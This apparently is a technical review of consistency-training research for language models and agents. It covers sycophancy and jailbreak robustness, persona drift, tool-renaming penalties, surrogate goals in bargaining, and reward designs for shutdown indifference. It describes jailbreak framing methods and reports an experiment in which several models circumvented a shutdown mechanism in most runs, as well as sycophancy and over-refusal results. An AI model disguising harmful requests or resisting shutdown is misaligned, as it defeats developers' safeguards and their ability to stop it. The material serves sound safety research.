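| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

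BCT and ACT did about equally well on the Gemma models, with gains of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points and little or no loss of accuracy on most of them. The gains on Gemini 2.5 Flash were much smaller, at about 3 points for BCT and less than 1 point for ACT, which also reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. DPO was the best method on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. DPO uses the same good responses as BCT but also trains against bad ones, so training against bad responses doesn't reliably help.

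### Comparing the two on jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues disguised harmful requests, for example by framing them as role-play or placing them in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the cases where the starting model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. The stale-data baseline used data from the previous generation of each model, and they did not run it on Gemma 2.

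They measured jailbreak success on two test sets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. To check for excessive refusals, they used harmless requests from XSTest and WildJailbreak that look harmful. Each cell below gives the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm (lower is better), followed by the percentage of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered.

| Model | Untrained | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
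|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 95.2 | – | 2.2 / 88.6 | 16.9 / 93.3 | 2.1 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 93.3 | – | 1.8 / 88.5 | 13.5 / 95.2 | 3.5 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 98.1 | 3.9 / 81.9 | 20.8 / 91.4 | 72.4 / 100.0 | 33.7 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 97.1 | 6.1 / 69.9 | 5.6 / 76.2 | 56.3 / 100.0 | 11.0 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 98.1 | 11.2 / 87.5 | 3.5 / 63.8 | 52.2 / 95.2 | 2.9 / 73.1 |

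BCT resisted jailbreaks better than ACT on all five models. The gap was modest on Gemma 2 and very large on the newer models, where ACT still let through more than half of the ClearHarm attacks. But models trained with BCT also refused more harmless requests, especially Gemini, where the share of WildJailbreak requests answered fell by 25 percentage points. Irpan and colleagues attribute this partly to how they selected runs, since other settings gave milder versions of both effects. They expect adding harmless examples to the training data to help, but didn't test this.

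ACT barely changed refusals of harmless requests on the Gemma models. It may have increased them on Gemini, where the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 89.5% to 81.4%. XSTest contributed only 86 requests, so the drop is seven requests and could be noise. The refusal scores also depend on a judge model, which agreed with the researchers' own labels 79% of the time on a sample chosen to be difficult.

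The two penalties seem to change the model in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the distance between the activations on the two prompts increased, and ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss. On Gemini, combining the penalties performed about the same as BCT alone. The researchers suspect that BCT's gradient outweighed ACT's, because they gave ACT a weight of only 0.0001.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) later found a different ranking in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, where they trained five models of 4 to 27 billion parameters to resist sycophancy. On held-out cues, ACT cut the average bias to 4% of its original level, while BCT only cut it to 78%. BCT also failed to reduce jailbreaks on Gemma 3 27B, where attack success on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51%. Their jailbreak training for that model used only 164 harmful requests, and they trained a small set of added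 parameters instead of the model's own. Either difference could have left BCT undertrained. At a minimum, BCT's strong results against jailbreaks depend on the training setup.

Gautam and colleagues also introduced two penalties on other parts of the network. One compares attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the other compares activations inside the feed-forward blocks. The attention penalty lowered the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 24% for Gemma 3 27B, but raised it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything before training.

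### Does it matter that the targets are fresh?

The KL identity supports part of Irpan and colleagues' argument against stale training data. If the saved responses come from an older, weaker model, the loss is lowest when the new model imitates the older model's answers, including its mistakes. With self-generated targets, the loss is lowest when the model answers as it already did without the cue.

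Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on GPT-3.5-Turbo answers, but only to 89.1% after BCT. However, training on the same answers lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by about 8 points and did not lower Gemma 2 27B's. If the older model's weakness fully explained these losses, the larger Gemma should have lost more than the smaller one. Irpan and colleagues ask whether a style mismatch could be part of the problem.

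The jailbreak results are mixed. Stale data gave better protection than BCT on Gemma 3 4B and 27B, but led to more refusals on WildJailbreak. On Gemini, it gave less protection against ClearHarm attacks, but the model answered more harmless requests. Models trained on stale jailbreak data scored only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU than those trained with BCT. The older models in this experiment were just one generation behind, which may be too little for the effect to show.

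The experiments don't test the other half of the argument, that fresh targets keep up with changes in the developer's guidelines. Fresh targets also carry a risk, since Africa and Mani show that consistency training can make some existing misbehaviour worse. Fresh data is probably the safer default when the old responses come from a much weaker model, but these results don't show that it is always better.

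### Persona drift

A model's character can also change with its context. If a prompt contains enough biographical facts about a person, the model may start answering as that person, even if each fact is harmless. Gautam and colleagues tested whether consistency training prevents this. They used 24 harmful personas, such as dictators and fictional villains, and 20 benign ones, such as scientists.

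The training set had 200 pairs, plus 200 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. In each pair, the perturbed prompt put 4 to 32 facts about Hitler before a question, and the target was the model's own answer to the question without the facts. In the test, the model answered two questions about its identity and two about its values, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, three times each for every persona. A judge model decided whether the tested model had adopted the persona and scored its values from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. The tested model was a Gemma with 27 billion parameters, though the paper calls it Gemma 3 in one place and Gemma 2 in another. The table shows the results with 32 facts in the prompt.

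| Measure | Untrained | BCT | ACT | Feed-forward penalty | Attention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts harmful persona (%) | 93 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| Values score, harmful personas | 11 | 100 | 69 | 100 | 49 |
| Adopts benign persona (%) | 97 | 0 | 49 | 0 | 52 |
| Values score, benign personas | 90 | 100 | 96 | 60 | 98 |

BCT eliminated the drift, including for the 43 personas not used in training, and training on facts about Gandhi worked just as well. The model had evidently learned not to adopt any persona from biographical facts. ACT was inconsistent. The model never adopted the Hitler or Saddam Hussein personas after ACT, but it still adopted Attila's every time.

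The four test questions were among the 19 used in training, so over three passes through the data the model was trained on each one about 30 times. The experiment therefore shows that BCT generalises to new personas on familiar questions, but not that the model would keep its character on new questions. We would also expect perfect scores for all 44 personas if the model had simply memorised the answers.

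### From single replies to agents

All of these tests except "Are you sure?" end with a single reply to a prompt prepared in advance. An agent writes much of its own context. If a misleading cue changes its first action, the next tool result will also be different, and soon no reference prompt will match the agent's situation. Even a low failure rate adds up over many steps. If an agent has a 3% chance of following a bad cue at each of 50 steps, and the steps are independent, it has a 78% chance of following at least one.

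Gautam and colleagues tested longer conversations, in which a simulated user rejected every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns and neutrally asked it to try again. By the last turn, a judge model found strong signs of distress in 62% of the untrained model's replies to everyday requests. They then trained the model on such conversations, using its calm answers to the original question as targets, some of which another model had edited for tone. BCT lowered the rate to 0%, but ACT raised it to 90%. The researchers attribute the increase to how little ACT had to match, since the reference prompt contained only the question and most of the long conversation had no counterpart in it.

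So BCT can work over many turns if the training data includes them. But the improvement didn't carry over consistently to other situations. When the same model received biographical facts about five harmful figures, its average values score rose from 53 to 63 if the facts came before the question and fell from 78 to 48 if they came after it. Imran and colleagues found a similar failure in GPT OSS 20B, an open reasoning model. BCT made it more likely to follow a wrong answer planted in an earlier turn, the only multi-turn bias they tested.

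Long agent sessions also cause drift that nobody planted. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found substantial persona drift in some of them. Compaction, where the software condenses the earlier conversation to save space, did not reliably reset it. A developer can't easily build a reference prompt for this drift, because the cause is the whole session, including the files and results that the agent needs.

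The single-reply results therefore support a fairly narrow use in agents, which is to make one decision robust to a cue that the developer can identify and remove. Prompt injection, where text that an agent reads contains hostile instructions, may be such a case. *RAISED* (2026) applies self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, to that problem.

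## Penalties that match an agent's choice of action

Matching whole responses stops working once a provider renames a tool, because a correct call has to contain the new name. Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), which Tajdini and colleagues published in October 2026, instead compares the probabilities of equivalent tools and ignores the wording of the rest of the response.

### Comparing actions instead of tokens

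A simpler penalty compares next-token probabilities. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses one to train models that handle images as well as text. An adversarial search finds a small shift in the numbers that represent the instruction. Training then penalises the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions under the clean and shifted prompts, at every token of the same response. This is reasonable when the answer doesn't depend on the instruction's wording.

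A token-level penalty fails when tools are renamed. Suppose the weather agent is about to write a tool name. Under the old interface it gives "forecast" a probability of 0.95 and "outlook" 0.001, and under the new interface the two swap. The agent is behaving consistently, but the token-level divergence is about 6.5. An update that lowers the divergence makes the agent less likely to write the only name that works.

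CIPR matches "forecast" with "outlook" before comparing their probabilities, so in this example it finds no difference.

### Building the two interfaces

CIPR first uses software to replace every tool and argument name with a neutral identifier, so that forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02). Tajdini and colleagues call this canonicalization. The descriptions, argument types and argument values stay the same, so the agent has to read the descriptions to tell the tools apart. When the agent is deployed, a small program, the adapter, makes the same substitution and translates the agent's calls back, so the real tools never change.

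Neutral names still leave shortcuts, such as a tool's position in the list. For each training example, the developer therefore builds a second, perturbed interface that adds a degraded copy of every tool. Some copies have a description marking them as deprecated or slower. Others lack an argument that the task needs. For example, the copy of a tool for querying a range of dates might lose the end date and gain an irrelevant width argument. The developer then gives all the tools new identifiers and shuffles both the tools and their arguments. The original forecast tool might become function_42 and its deprecated copy function_73, so that only their descriptions or arguments distinguish them.

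### Reading an action distribution

CIPR compares the agent's choices at its decision points, which are the moments when it starts a tool call or starts the message that closes its turn. CIPR reads the probability of each option from the model's token probabilities in one forward pass:

P(tool a) = P(open a call) × P(name of a | call opened) / Σ P(name of b | call opened)

P(no call) = 1 − P(open a call)

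The sum runs over the tools on the list. If a name spans several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each given the ones before it.

Suppose the agent opens a call with probability 0.9, and then assigns 0.72 to function_01, 0.08 to function_02 and a total of 0.20 to names that aren't on the list. Dividing the first two by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.9 and 0.1. The agent's action distribution is then 0.81 for function_01, 0.09 for function_02 and 0.10 for no call. The division discards the 0.20, so the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from inventing tools, and the task loss has to do so instead.

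The penalty also ignores the arguments of a call, such as the city and date. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that agents are much more consistent in the sequence of tools they call than in the arguments they supply. If that is right, CIPR targets the part of an agent's behaviour that needs less correction.

### The two penalty terms

CIPR adds two penalties to the task loss. The first, the rescoring term, holds a response fixed. The developer takes a response that the agent wrote under the reference interface, changes the tool names throughout the prompt and the response, and runs the model over both versions. With pₜ as the action distribution at decision t in the original and p̃ₜ as the distribution at the same point in the renamed copy, the term is

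rescoring penalty = mean over t of KL( p̃ₜ ‖ sg(pₜ) )

This term is suitable when only the names have changed, since the agent's reasoning is still valid.

Once twins appear in the list, the agent ought to reason differently, for instance by noticing that one tool is deprecated. A fixed response would leave no room for this. The second penalty, the rollout term, therefore lets the agent respond freely under each interface. The developer samples a group of rollouts from each, averages the action distributions within each rollout and then across the group, and compares the two averages:

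rollout penalty = KL( average under perturbed interface ‖ sg( average under reference interface ) )

Tajdini and colleagues gave the two penalties small weights, 0.02 and 0.005.

Averaging loses information such as the order of calls, so an agent that looks up the coordinates before fetching the forecast has the same average as one that makes the two calls in the wrong order. The averages are also noisy with only four rollouts per interface. If an agent's choices vary from one rollout to the next, the two interfaces' averages will usually differ by chance, so the penalty will be above zero on average even when the interface has no effect on the agent's behavior.

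### Which way round the divergence goes

In BCT, the reference distribution comes first in the KL divergence and the perturbed one second, because the developer samples responses from the reference distribution. CIPR could use either order because it sums over a short list of tools. In its penalty, the perturbed distribution comes first.

The order matters most for the twins. Suppose the agent uses the right tool with probability 0.9 under the reference interface and otherwise makes no call. Under the perturbed interface, it uses the right tool with probability 0.8 and a twin with probability 0.1. In BCT's order the divergence is only 0.11, because the twin contributes nothing to the sum. In CIPR's order the twin's term contains the logarithm of 0.1 divided by zero, which is infinite. Tajdini and colleagues replace the zero with 10⁻¹², which gives a divergence of 2.44.

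CIPR therefore heavily penalises any probability on a twin, and the size of the penalty depends on a fairly arbitrary constant. If the constant were 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹², the divergence would be 1.06. The rollout term acts almost like a label marking the twins as wrong answers, and the developer can supply that label without knowing which of the original tools is right.

### Results on function calling

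Tajdini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-4B on 3,920 examples. The task loss was GRPO with rewards for correct calls and correct format. They tested the models on 2,501 single-turn requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), under 13 types of perturbation not used in training.

Seven of the types add typos to the request or distracting tools to the list. The other six add an equivalent tool that costs more or responds more slowly. The worse tool keeps the familiar name, and the better one gets a new name. In one example, a tool that retrieves the origin of a religion costs $0.01 per call under its new name, and a copy under the old name costs $0.21. Each of these six types has an explicit and an implicit version. In the explicit version, the user asks for the cheaper or faster option. In the implicit version, the user only asks the agent to first describe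 the tools and their important properties. The scoring counts choosing the worse tool as a mistake in both versions, which is debatable in the implicit one because the user has expressed no preference.

The main baseline is multi-interface training, which uses the same perturbed interfaces and task rewards but no consistency penalty. This baseline and most of the perturbation types come from *AgentRobustBench* (2026). In that paper's experiments, training a 3-billion-parameter model on perturbed examples closed about 27% of the gap caused by runtime failures, even though the training included no such failures. Multi-interface training is therefore a strong baseline, since varying the interface can also help with problems absent from training.

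The table gives the percentage of requests for which the agent called the right tool with the right arguments. The last column is the mean of the three held-out groups.

| Model and training | Original interface | Typos and distractors | Cost and latency, explicit | Cost and latency, implicit | Held-out mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 63.7 | 59.9 | 24.2 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 40.6 |
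| The same model with the adapter | 70.7 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 33.5 | 49.5 |
| Multi-interface training | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| CIPR | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 55.3 | 73.9 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 | 76.4 |
| The same model with the adapter | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 52.3 | 73.4 |
| Multi-interface training | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 | 79.7 |
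| CIPR | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 | 80.7 |

On Qwen2.5-3B, CIPR beats standard reinforcement learning by 15.5 points on the held-out mean, but the penalty accounts for only 1.9 of those points. Putting the adapter in front of the standard model adds 8.9, and training on neutral names and perturbed interfaces adds another 4.7. On Qwen3.5-4B, the adapter alone lowers the mean by 3.0 points, the varied training adds 6.3 and the penalty adds 1.0. The penalty's largest gain in any group is 2.7 points.

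Tajdini and colleagues argue that the cost and latency tests are the hardest because training never rewards the agent for preferring a cheaper or faster tool. This is not quite right for latency, because some twins are described as slower and calling a twin earns the same reward as any other wrong call. Training therefore does favour avoiding tools described as slow. On Qwen2.5-3B, the penalty added about 4.1 points on the latency types and only 0.7 on the cost types, which fits this explanation. But on Qwen3.5-4B, the implicit cost types gained more (2.7 points) than the implicit latency types (1.8), so similarity to the twins can't fully explain the gains.

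Each configuration had only one training run. The 95% confidence intervals, with half-widths of up to 2 points, account for the choice of test requests but not for variation between runs. An advantage of 1 to 3 points could therefore partly be luck, though CIPR came out ahead in all three held-out groups on both models, which is somewhat reassuring.

### What the training data contributes

The ablations on Qwen2.5-3B vary the perturbed interface and switch the penalty on and off. They use the explicit cost and latency tests, with either the better or the worse tool listed first. An agent that reads the descriptions should do equally well in both orders.

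| Perturbed interface in training | Penalty | Better tool first | Worse tool first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins and reordering | yes | 60.5 | 46.9 | 53.7 |
| Twins and reordering | no | 56.7 | 46.7 | 51.7 |
| Reordering only | yes | 36.3 | 59.9 | 48.1 |
| Reordering only | no | 37.0 | 58.1 | 47.5 |
| One added tool | yes | 70.8 | 16.5 | 43.7 |
| One added tool | no | 72.0 | 16.1 | 44.1 |

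Removing the twins lowers the mean by 5.6 points, compared with 2.0 for removing the penalty. When training added a single near-duplicate tool instead of the twins, the agent learned to rely on position, and the penalty did not correct this. A consistency penalty discourages a shortcut only if the shortcut gives different answers on the paired interfaces.

Nearly all of the penalty's gain with twins comes from cases where the better tool is first. When the worse tool is first, the gain is only 0.2 points. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two orders from 10.0 to 13.6 points. We would not expect this if the penalty made the agent read descriptions more carefully, but the evidence is weak because there was only one run each.

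One further run comes close to comparing a penalty with a designed reward. Tajdini and colleagues left out the consistency penalty and gave calls to a twin a lower reward than other wrong calls. The mean was 51.4%, compared with 51.7% with the ordinary reward. Lowering the reward for calls to twins therefore didn't help, while the consistency terms did. This is only suggestive, because the reward and the penalty measured different things. The rescoring term doesn't involve twins, and nobody rewarded the agent for agreement between interfaces.

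### Renamed actions in an online shop

WebShop is a simulated online shop where an agent acts through two commands, "search" and "click". *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) showed that agents fine-tuned on recorded sessions can depend on command names like these. In one of its logs, an agent issues a "click" command, is told that the action is invalid, and issues another "click" anyway.

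Tajdini and colleagues repeated the test with AgentLM-7B, an agent trained in this way. Renaming the commands to "find" and "press" reduced its score from 78.9 to 5.5. They then trained a copy of the agent to match the original's behaviour under neutral names, and added the rescoring term. The copy scored 76.0 with "find" and "press", even without the adapter.

With the adapter, the trained agent scored 81.0 and the original agent scored 75.7. A developer who can put an adapter in front of the agent can therefore remove most of the problem without any training. The comparison also omits distillation without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed to the 76.0. When "search" and "click" swapped names, both agents scored zero without the adapter. Training had not taught the agent to disregard a misleading name, so CIPR still needs the adapter at inference. The function-calling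 results also suggest that names still influence the agent's choices after training. On the explicit cost and latency tests, the CIPR-trained Qwen2.5-3B got 28.7% with the original names and the better tool first, compared with 60.5% with neutral names.

### Where CIPR did worse

Most of the tests involve a single request, so the value of CIPR for longer tasks is uncertain. On τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer over many turns, the CIPR version of Qwen3.5-4B had the smallest gap between its score on the original interface and its average score on perturbed ones, but this was because its original score was low. It scored 68.0 on airline tasks and 57.3 on retail tasks, compared with 76.0 and 66.7 for standard reinforcement learning, which also did better under every group of perturbations. The airline scores have a margin of error of 12 to 14 points. Multi-interface training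 scored 58.1 on retail tasks, so the penalty probably did not cause most of the loss there.

The penalty appeared to hurt performance on RoTBench, which corrupts the names of tools and arguments. With neutral names, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.0% on the corrupted lists after multi-interface training but 39.7% after CIPR. This 9-point loss is larger than CIPR's gain over multi-interface training on any single perturbation type in BFCL. On Qwen2.5-3B, the two methods tied at 36.3%.

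Tajdini and colleagues point out that a model can partly satisfy the penalty by moving probability onto "no call" under both interfaces. On the implicit cost and latency tests, the CIPR version of Qwen3.5-4B failed to call any tool on 388 more of the 30,012 items than the standard model did. In one case, a user ordered a burger, and the agent described both ordering tools, correctly identified the cheaper one, and then asked whether to go ahead. The comparison is with standard training, however, so the varied interfaces, rather than the penalty, may have caused some of the increase.

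Argument errors hardly changed, as we would expect, because the penalty doesn't cover arguments. When the agent called the right tool, its arguments were wrong 11.6% of the time after CIPR and 12.1% after standard training.

### Treating a substitute threat like a real one

Two situations that call for the same decision can differ in content as well as in tool names. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) studied a bargaining example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Suppose an AI agent makes decisions for Bob, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob's business suffers and Alice has wasted $100.

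Bob can reduce the possible harm by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that serves as a substitute target for threats. He tells the agent to treat the advertisements and Alice burning $100 of her own money as equally bad. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an earlier account from the Center on Long-Term Risk, says the substitute should be unrelated to what Bob already cares about, because otherwise Alice could make one threat that targets both.

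The agent has to give in to the substitute threat as often as to the ordinary one. If it gives in less often, Alice has a reason to go back to threatening Bob's business. The requirement is that the agent choose consistently between two actions, giving in and refusing.

Oesterheld and colleagues compared four ways to make an agent respond to a substitute threat as it would to the ordinary one. The simplest is a prompt that explains the surrogate goal, and the second is fine-tuning. The third uses separate prompts for three steps, which are to detect a substitute threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation. The fourth adds fine-tuning of the translation model to these steps. The three-step method works like CIPR's adapter, but with a language model in place of a fixed program. In both, the agent makes its decision on the reference version and never sees the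 altered one. If the detection and translation are correct, the agent responds to both threats in the same way without any training on the decision itself.

### What the fine-tuning compares

The ideal loss that Oesterheld and colleagues describe would be a consistency penalty:

loss = distance( P(give in | substitute threat), P₀(give in | ordinary threat) )

where P₀ is the probability under the frozen starting model. They suggest that a developer could add a second term to hold the response to ordinary threats in place.

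They didn't train with this loss. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, which only accepted pairs of inputs and written outputs, not target probabilities. They also wanted the model to reason before deciding, which makes it infeasible to compute the overall probability of giving in.

The study therefore trains the model to imitate constructed answers rather than applying a consistency penalty to its decision. In variant A, the researchers sampled the model's own responses to an ordinary threat and trained it to give those responses to the substitute threat. This is essentially BCT, except that they later discarded some responses so that every variant had the same amount of data. The training also had the model answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about a different threat, which Oesterheld and colleagues accept is somewhat unnatural.

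Variant B used GPT-4's responses to the ordinary threats. In variant C, GPT-4 responded to the substitute threats with the surrogate goal explained in the prompt, so its reasoning discussed the goal. GPT-4 didn't give in at the same rate as the original model, so the researchers discarded responses until the proportions matched. For example, if the original model gave in 2 times out of 10 and GPT-4 5 times out of 10, they would keep two responses that gave in for every eight that refused. These variants train for consistency through the mix of responses in the dataset, and the loss doesn't compare the two threats.

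With an open model, a developer could get closer to the ideal loss by sampling some reasoning under each threat, measuring the model's probability of giving in after each sample, and comparing the averages for each threat. CIPR's rollout term does this for tools, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not test it for threats.

### Measuring the deviation

The dataset has 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly substitute. The researchers fine-tuned on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. They sampled 20 responses to each threat. They then measured the squared difference between the fine-tuned model's probability of giving in to the substitute and the original model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat.

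Squaring the difference between two observed rates overstates the inconsistency, because the rates differ by chance. If the model gives in to both threats with a true probability of 0.5, the observed difference over 20 samples each has an average square of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the estimated variance of each rate:

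estimate = (x̄ − ȳ)² − s²(x)/n − s²(y)/n

where x̄ and ȳ are the observed rates, s² is the sample variance and n is the number of samples. If the model gives in to 12 substitute threats and 9 ordinary ones out of 20, the squared difference is 0.0225 but the estimate is −0.003. The true value can't be negative, but removing the bias requires individual estimates to fall below zero sometimes. The estimates become informative when the researchers average them over many scenarios.

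An agent that always or never gives in would pass this test trivially. In early trials, some models never gave in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless and ordinary threats at the same rate. The researchers rewrote the basic prompt to make responses more varied and discriminating. They also added pointless threats to the training and test data, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

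### Results and side effects

Fine-tuning matched responses to the two threats most closely. The three-step method did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, with some estimates below zero. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation step, so its three-step result covers only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

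Training on the model's own responses worked better across the measures than training on responses from GPT-4, a stronger model. Irpan and colleagues found that answers from an older model could damage a newer one. Both results favour self-generated targets, although GPT-4's responses also went through the extra filtering.

The three-step method had the smallest side effects. The researchers tested for these with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. The agent's behaviour should stay the same in these scenarios. Converting roughly from the squared differences, the probability of acting to save the money changed by 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-step method, a little over 5 with the simple prompt and reasoning, and about 9 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had evidently made the model give at least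 a little weight to burning money outside bargaining.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. All these models are several generations old, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the size of the effects.

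Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that their results support the three-step method overall, even though fine-tuning was slightly more precise on the main measure. The three-step method's advantage depends on being able to translate a response to one situation into a matching response to the other. If Bob's agent can answer the advertisements with a positive campaign of its own, it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. CIPR has the same difficulty with more complex actions. Tajdini and colleagues note that it is easy to tell which tools in two lists are equivalent, but harder to tell which edits to a program are.

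## Reward functions designed for indifference to shutdown

Oesterheld and colleagues wanted an agent to treat two kinds of threat alike. Other researchers want an agent to be indifferent to whether it is switched off early or late, so that it has no reason to interfere with the switch. Two recent designs use rewards to train this indifference. Both are complex because the obvious rewards for accepting shutdown train the wrong behavior.

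### The shutdown problem

An agent usually gets more done if it stays on, so almost any task gives it some reason to avoid being switched off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) models an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely to be pressed, or press it itself. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers to stay on will prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will press it. A developer wants the agent to do its job without doing either.

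There is some evidence of the first problem in language models. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence about whether agents would resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic. The likelihood of such resistance affects how much performance a developer should give up to prevent it.

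### No preference about run length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, while still having preferences between runs of the same length. A run is one rollout from start to shutdown. They count an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

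Suppose an agent collects coins, and can have a short run with 2 coins, a long run with 3 or a long run with 4. It should always choose 4 coins over 3, because those runs are equally long, but it should choose at random between the short run and either long run. An extra coin on one side would break indifference in the usual sense, but it doesn't break this kind. The agent also can't be described as maximising a score, because the short run would have to tie with both long runs, and the long runs would then tie with each other.

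Outside a simple test, an agent can rarely choose how long it runs. It can only change the odds, for example by distracting someone who could shut it down. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose lengths at random wouldn't sacrifice anything to change those odds, because doing so would be like freely deciding to toss a coin and then paying to bias it. They expect training for general competence to remove such self-defeating behaviour, but they describe the argument as somewhat speculative.

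### Neutrality and Usefulness

Thornley and colleagues measure the two halves of the goal separately. With P(l) as the probability that the agent's run has length l,

Neutrality = − Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

This is the entropy of the run length, in bits. With two possible lengths, it ranges from 0, when the agent always picks the same one, to 1, when it picks each half the time. An agent that picks the long run 70% of the time scores 0.88.

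Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins collected in runs of length l) / (most coins possible in runs of length l)

An agent can have a perfect Usefulness score and still collect fewer coins on average than it could. Suppose the best short run has 2 coins and the best long run has 4. An agent that picks each length half the time and always collects the maximum for that length has a Usefulness of 1, but it averages 3 coins, while an agent that always extended its run could collect 4. Thornley and colleagues chose this definition because rewarding the total number of coins would teach the agent to prefer long runs.

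### The DReST reward

A reward for a single run can't make an agent choose at random. If the long run scores higher the agent learns to choose it every time, and if the scores are equal it has no reason to mix. Thornley and colleagues therefore score runs in series. The agent plays the same small task many times, and its reward for choosing a length falls as it repeats that length. They call this Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. In the i-th run of a series, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

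reward = b^( N − (i − 1)/k ) × c/m

N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length. The base b is a constant between 0 and 1. The paper writes it as λ, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight. The fraction c/m rewards doing the task well and puts short and long runs on the same scale. The power of b is above 1 if the agent has chosen this length less often than under an even split, and below 1 if it has chosen it more often.

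For example, in a series of four runs with two possible lengths and b = 0.9, an agent that always collects the maximum has c/m = 1. If it repeats its first choice in the second run, the exponent is 1 − ½ = ½ and the reward is 0.949. If it switches, the exponent is 0 − ½ = −½ and the reward is 1.054. The table shows three agents' results over the series.

| Run | Always long | Alternates | Picks at random, even odds (average) |
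|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 1.054 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 1.054 | 1.004 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

An agent earns more by alternating than by choosing at random, but alternating would defeat the purpose, because the agent would then have a definite choice in every run. Thornley and colleagues prevent this by making the runs in a series look identical to the agent. It then has to use the same probabilities every time, and they prove that the best such policy is maximally Neutral and maximally Useful. A language-model agent could tell the runs apart if it has notes or a memory that carries over between them.

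The incentive to choose evenly is weak near the optimum and grows stronger further from it. Over a series of 32 runs, the length used in most of the later experiments, an agent that picks the long run half the time earns 32.7 on average. One that picks it 70% of the time earns 30.6, and one that always picks it earns 15.9. A smaller b strengthens the incentive but makes the rewards vary more. In the last of 32 runs, the multiplier ranges from 0.20 to 5.1 with b = 0.9, and from 0.03 to 32 with b = 0.8.

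### Results in gridworlds

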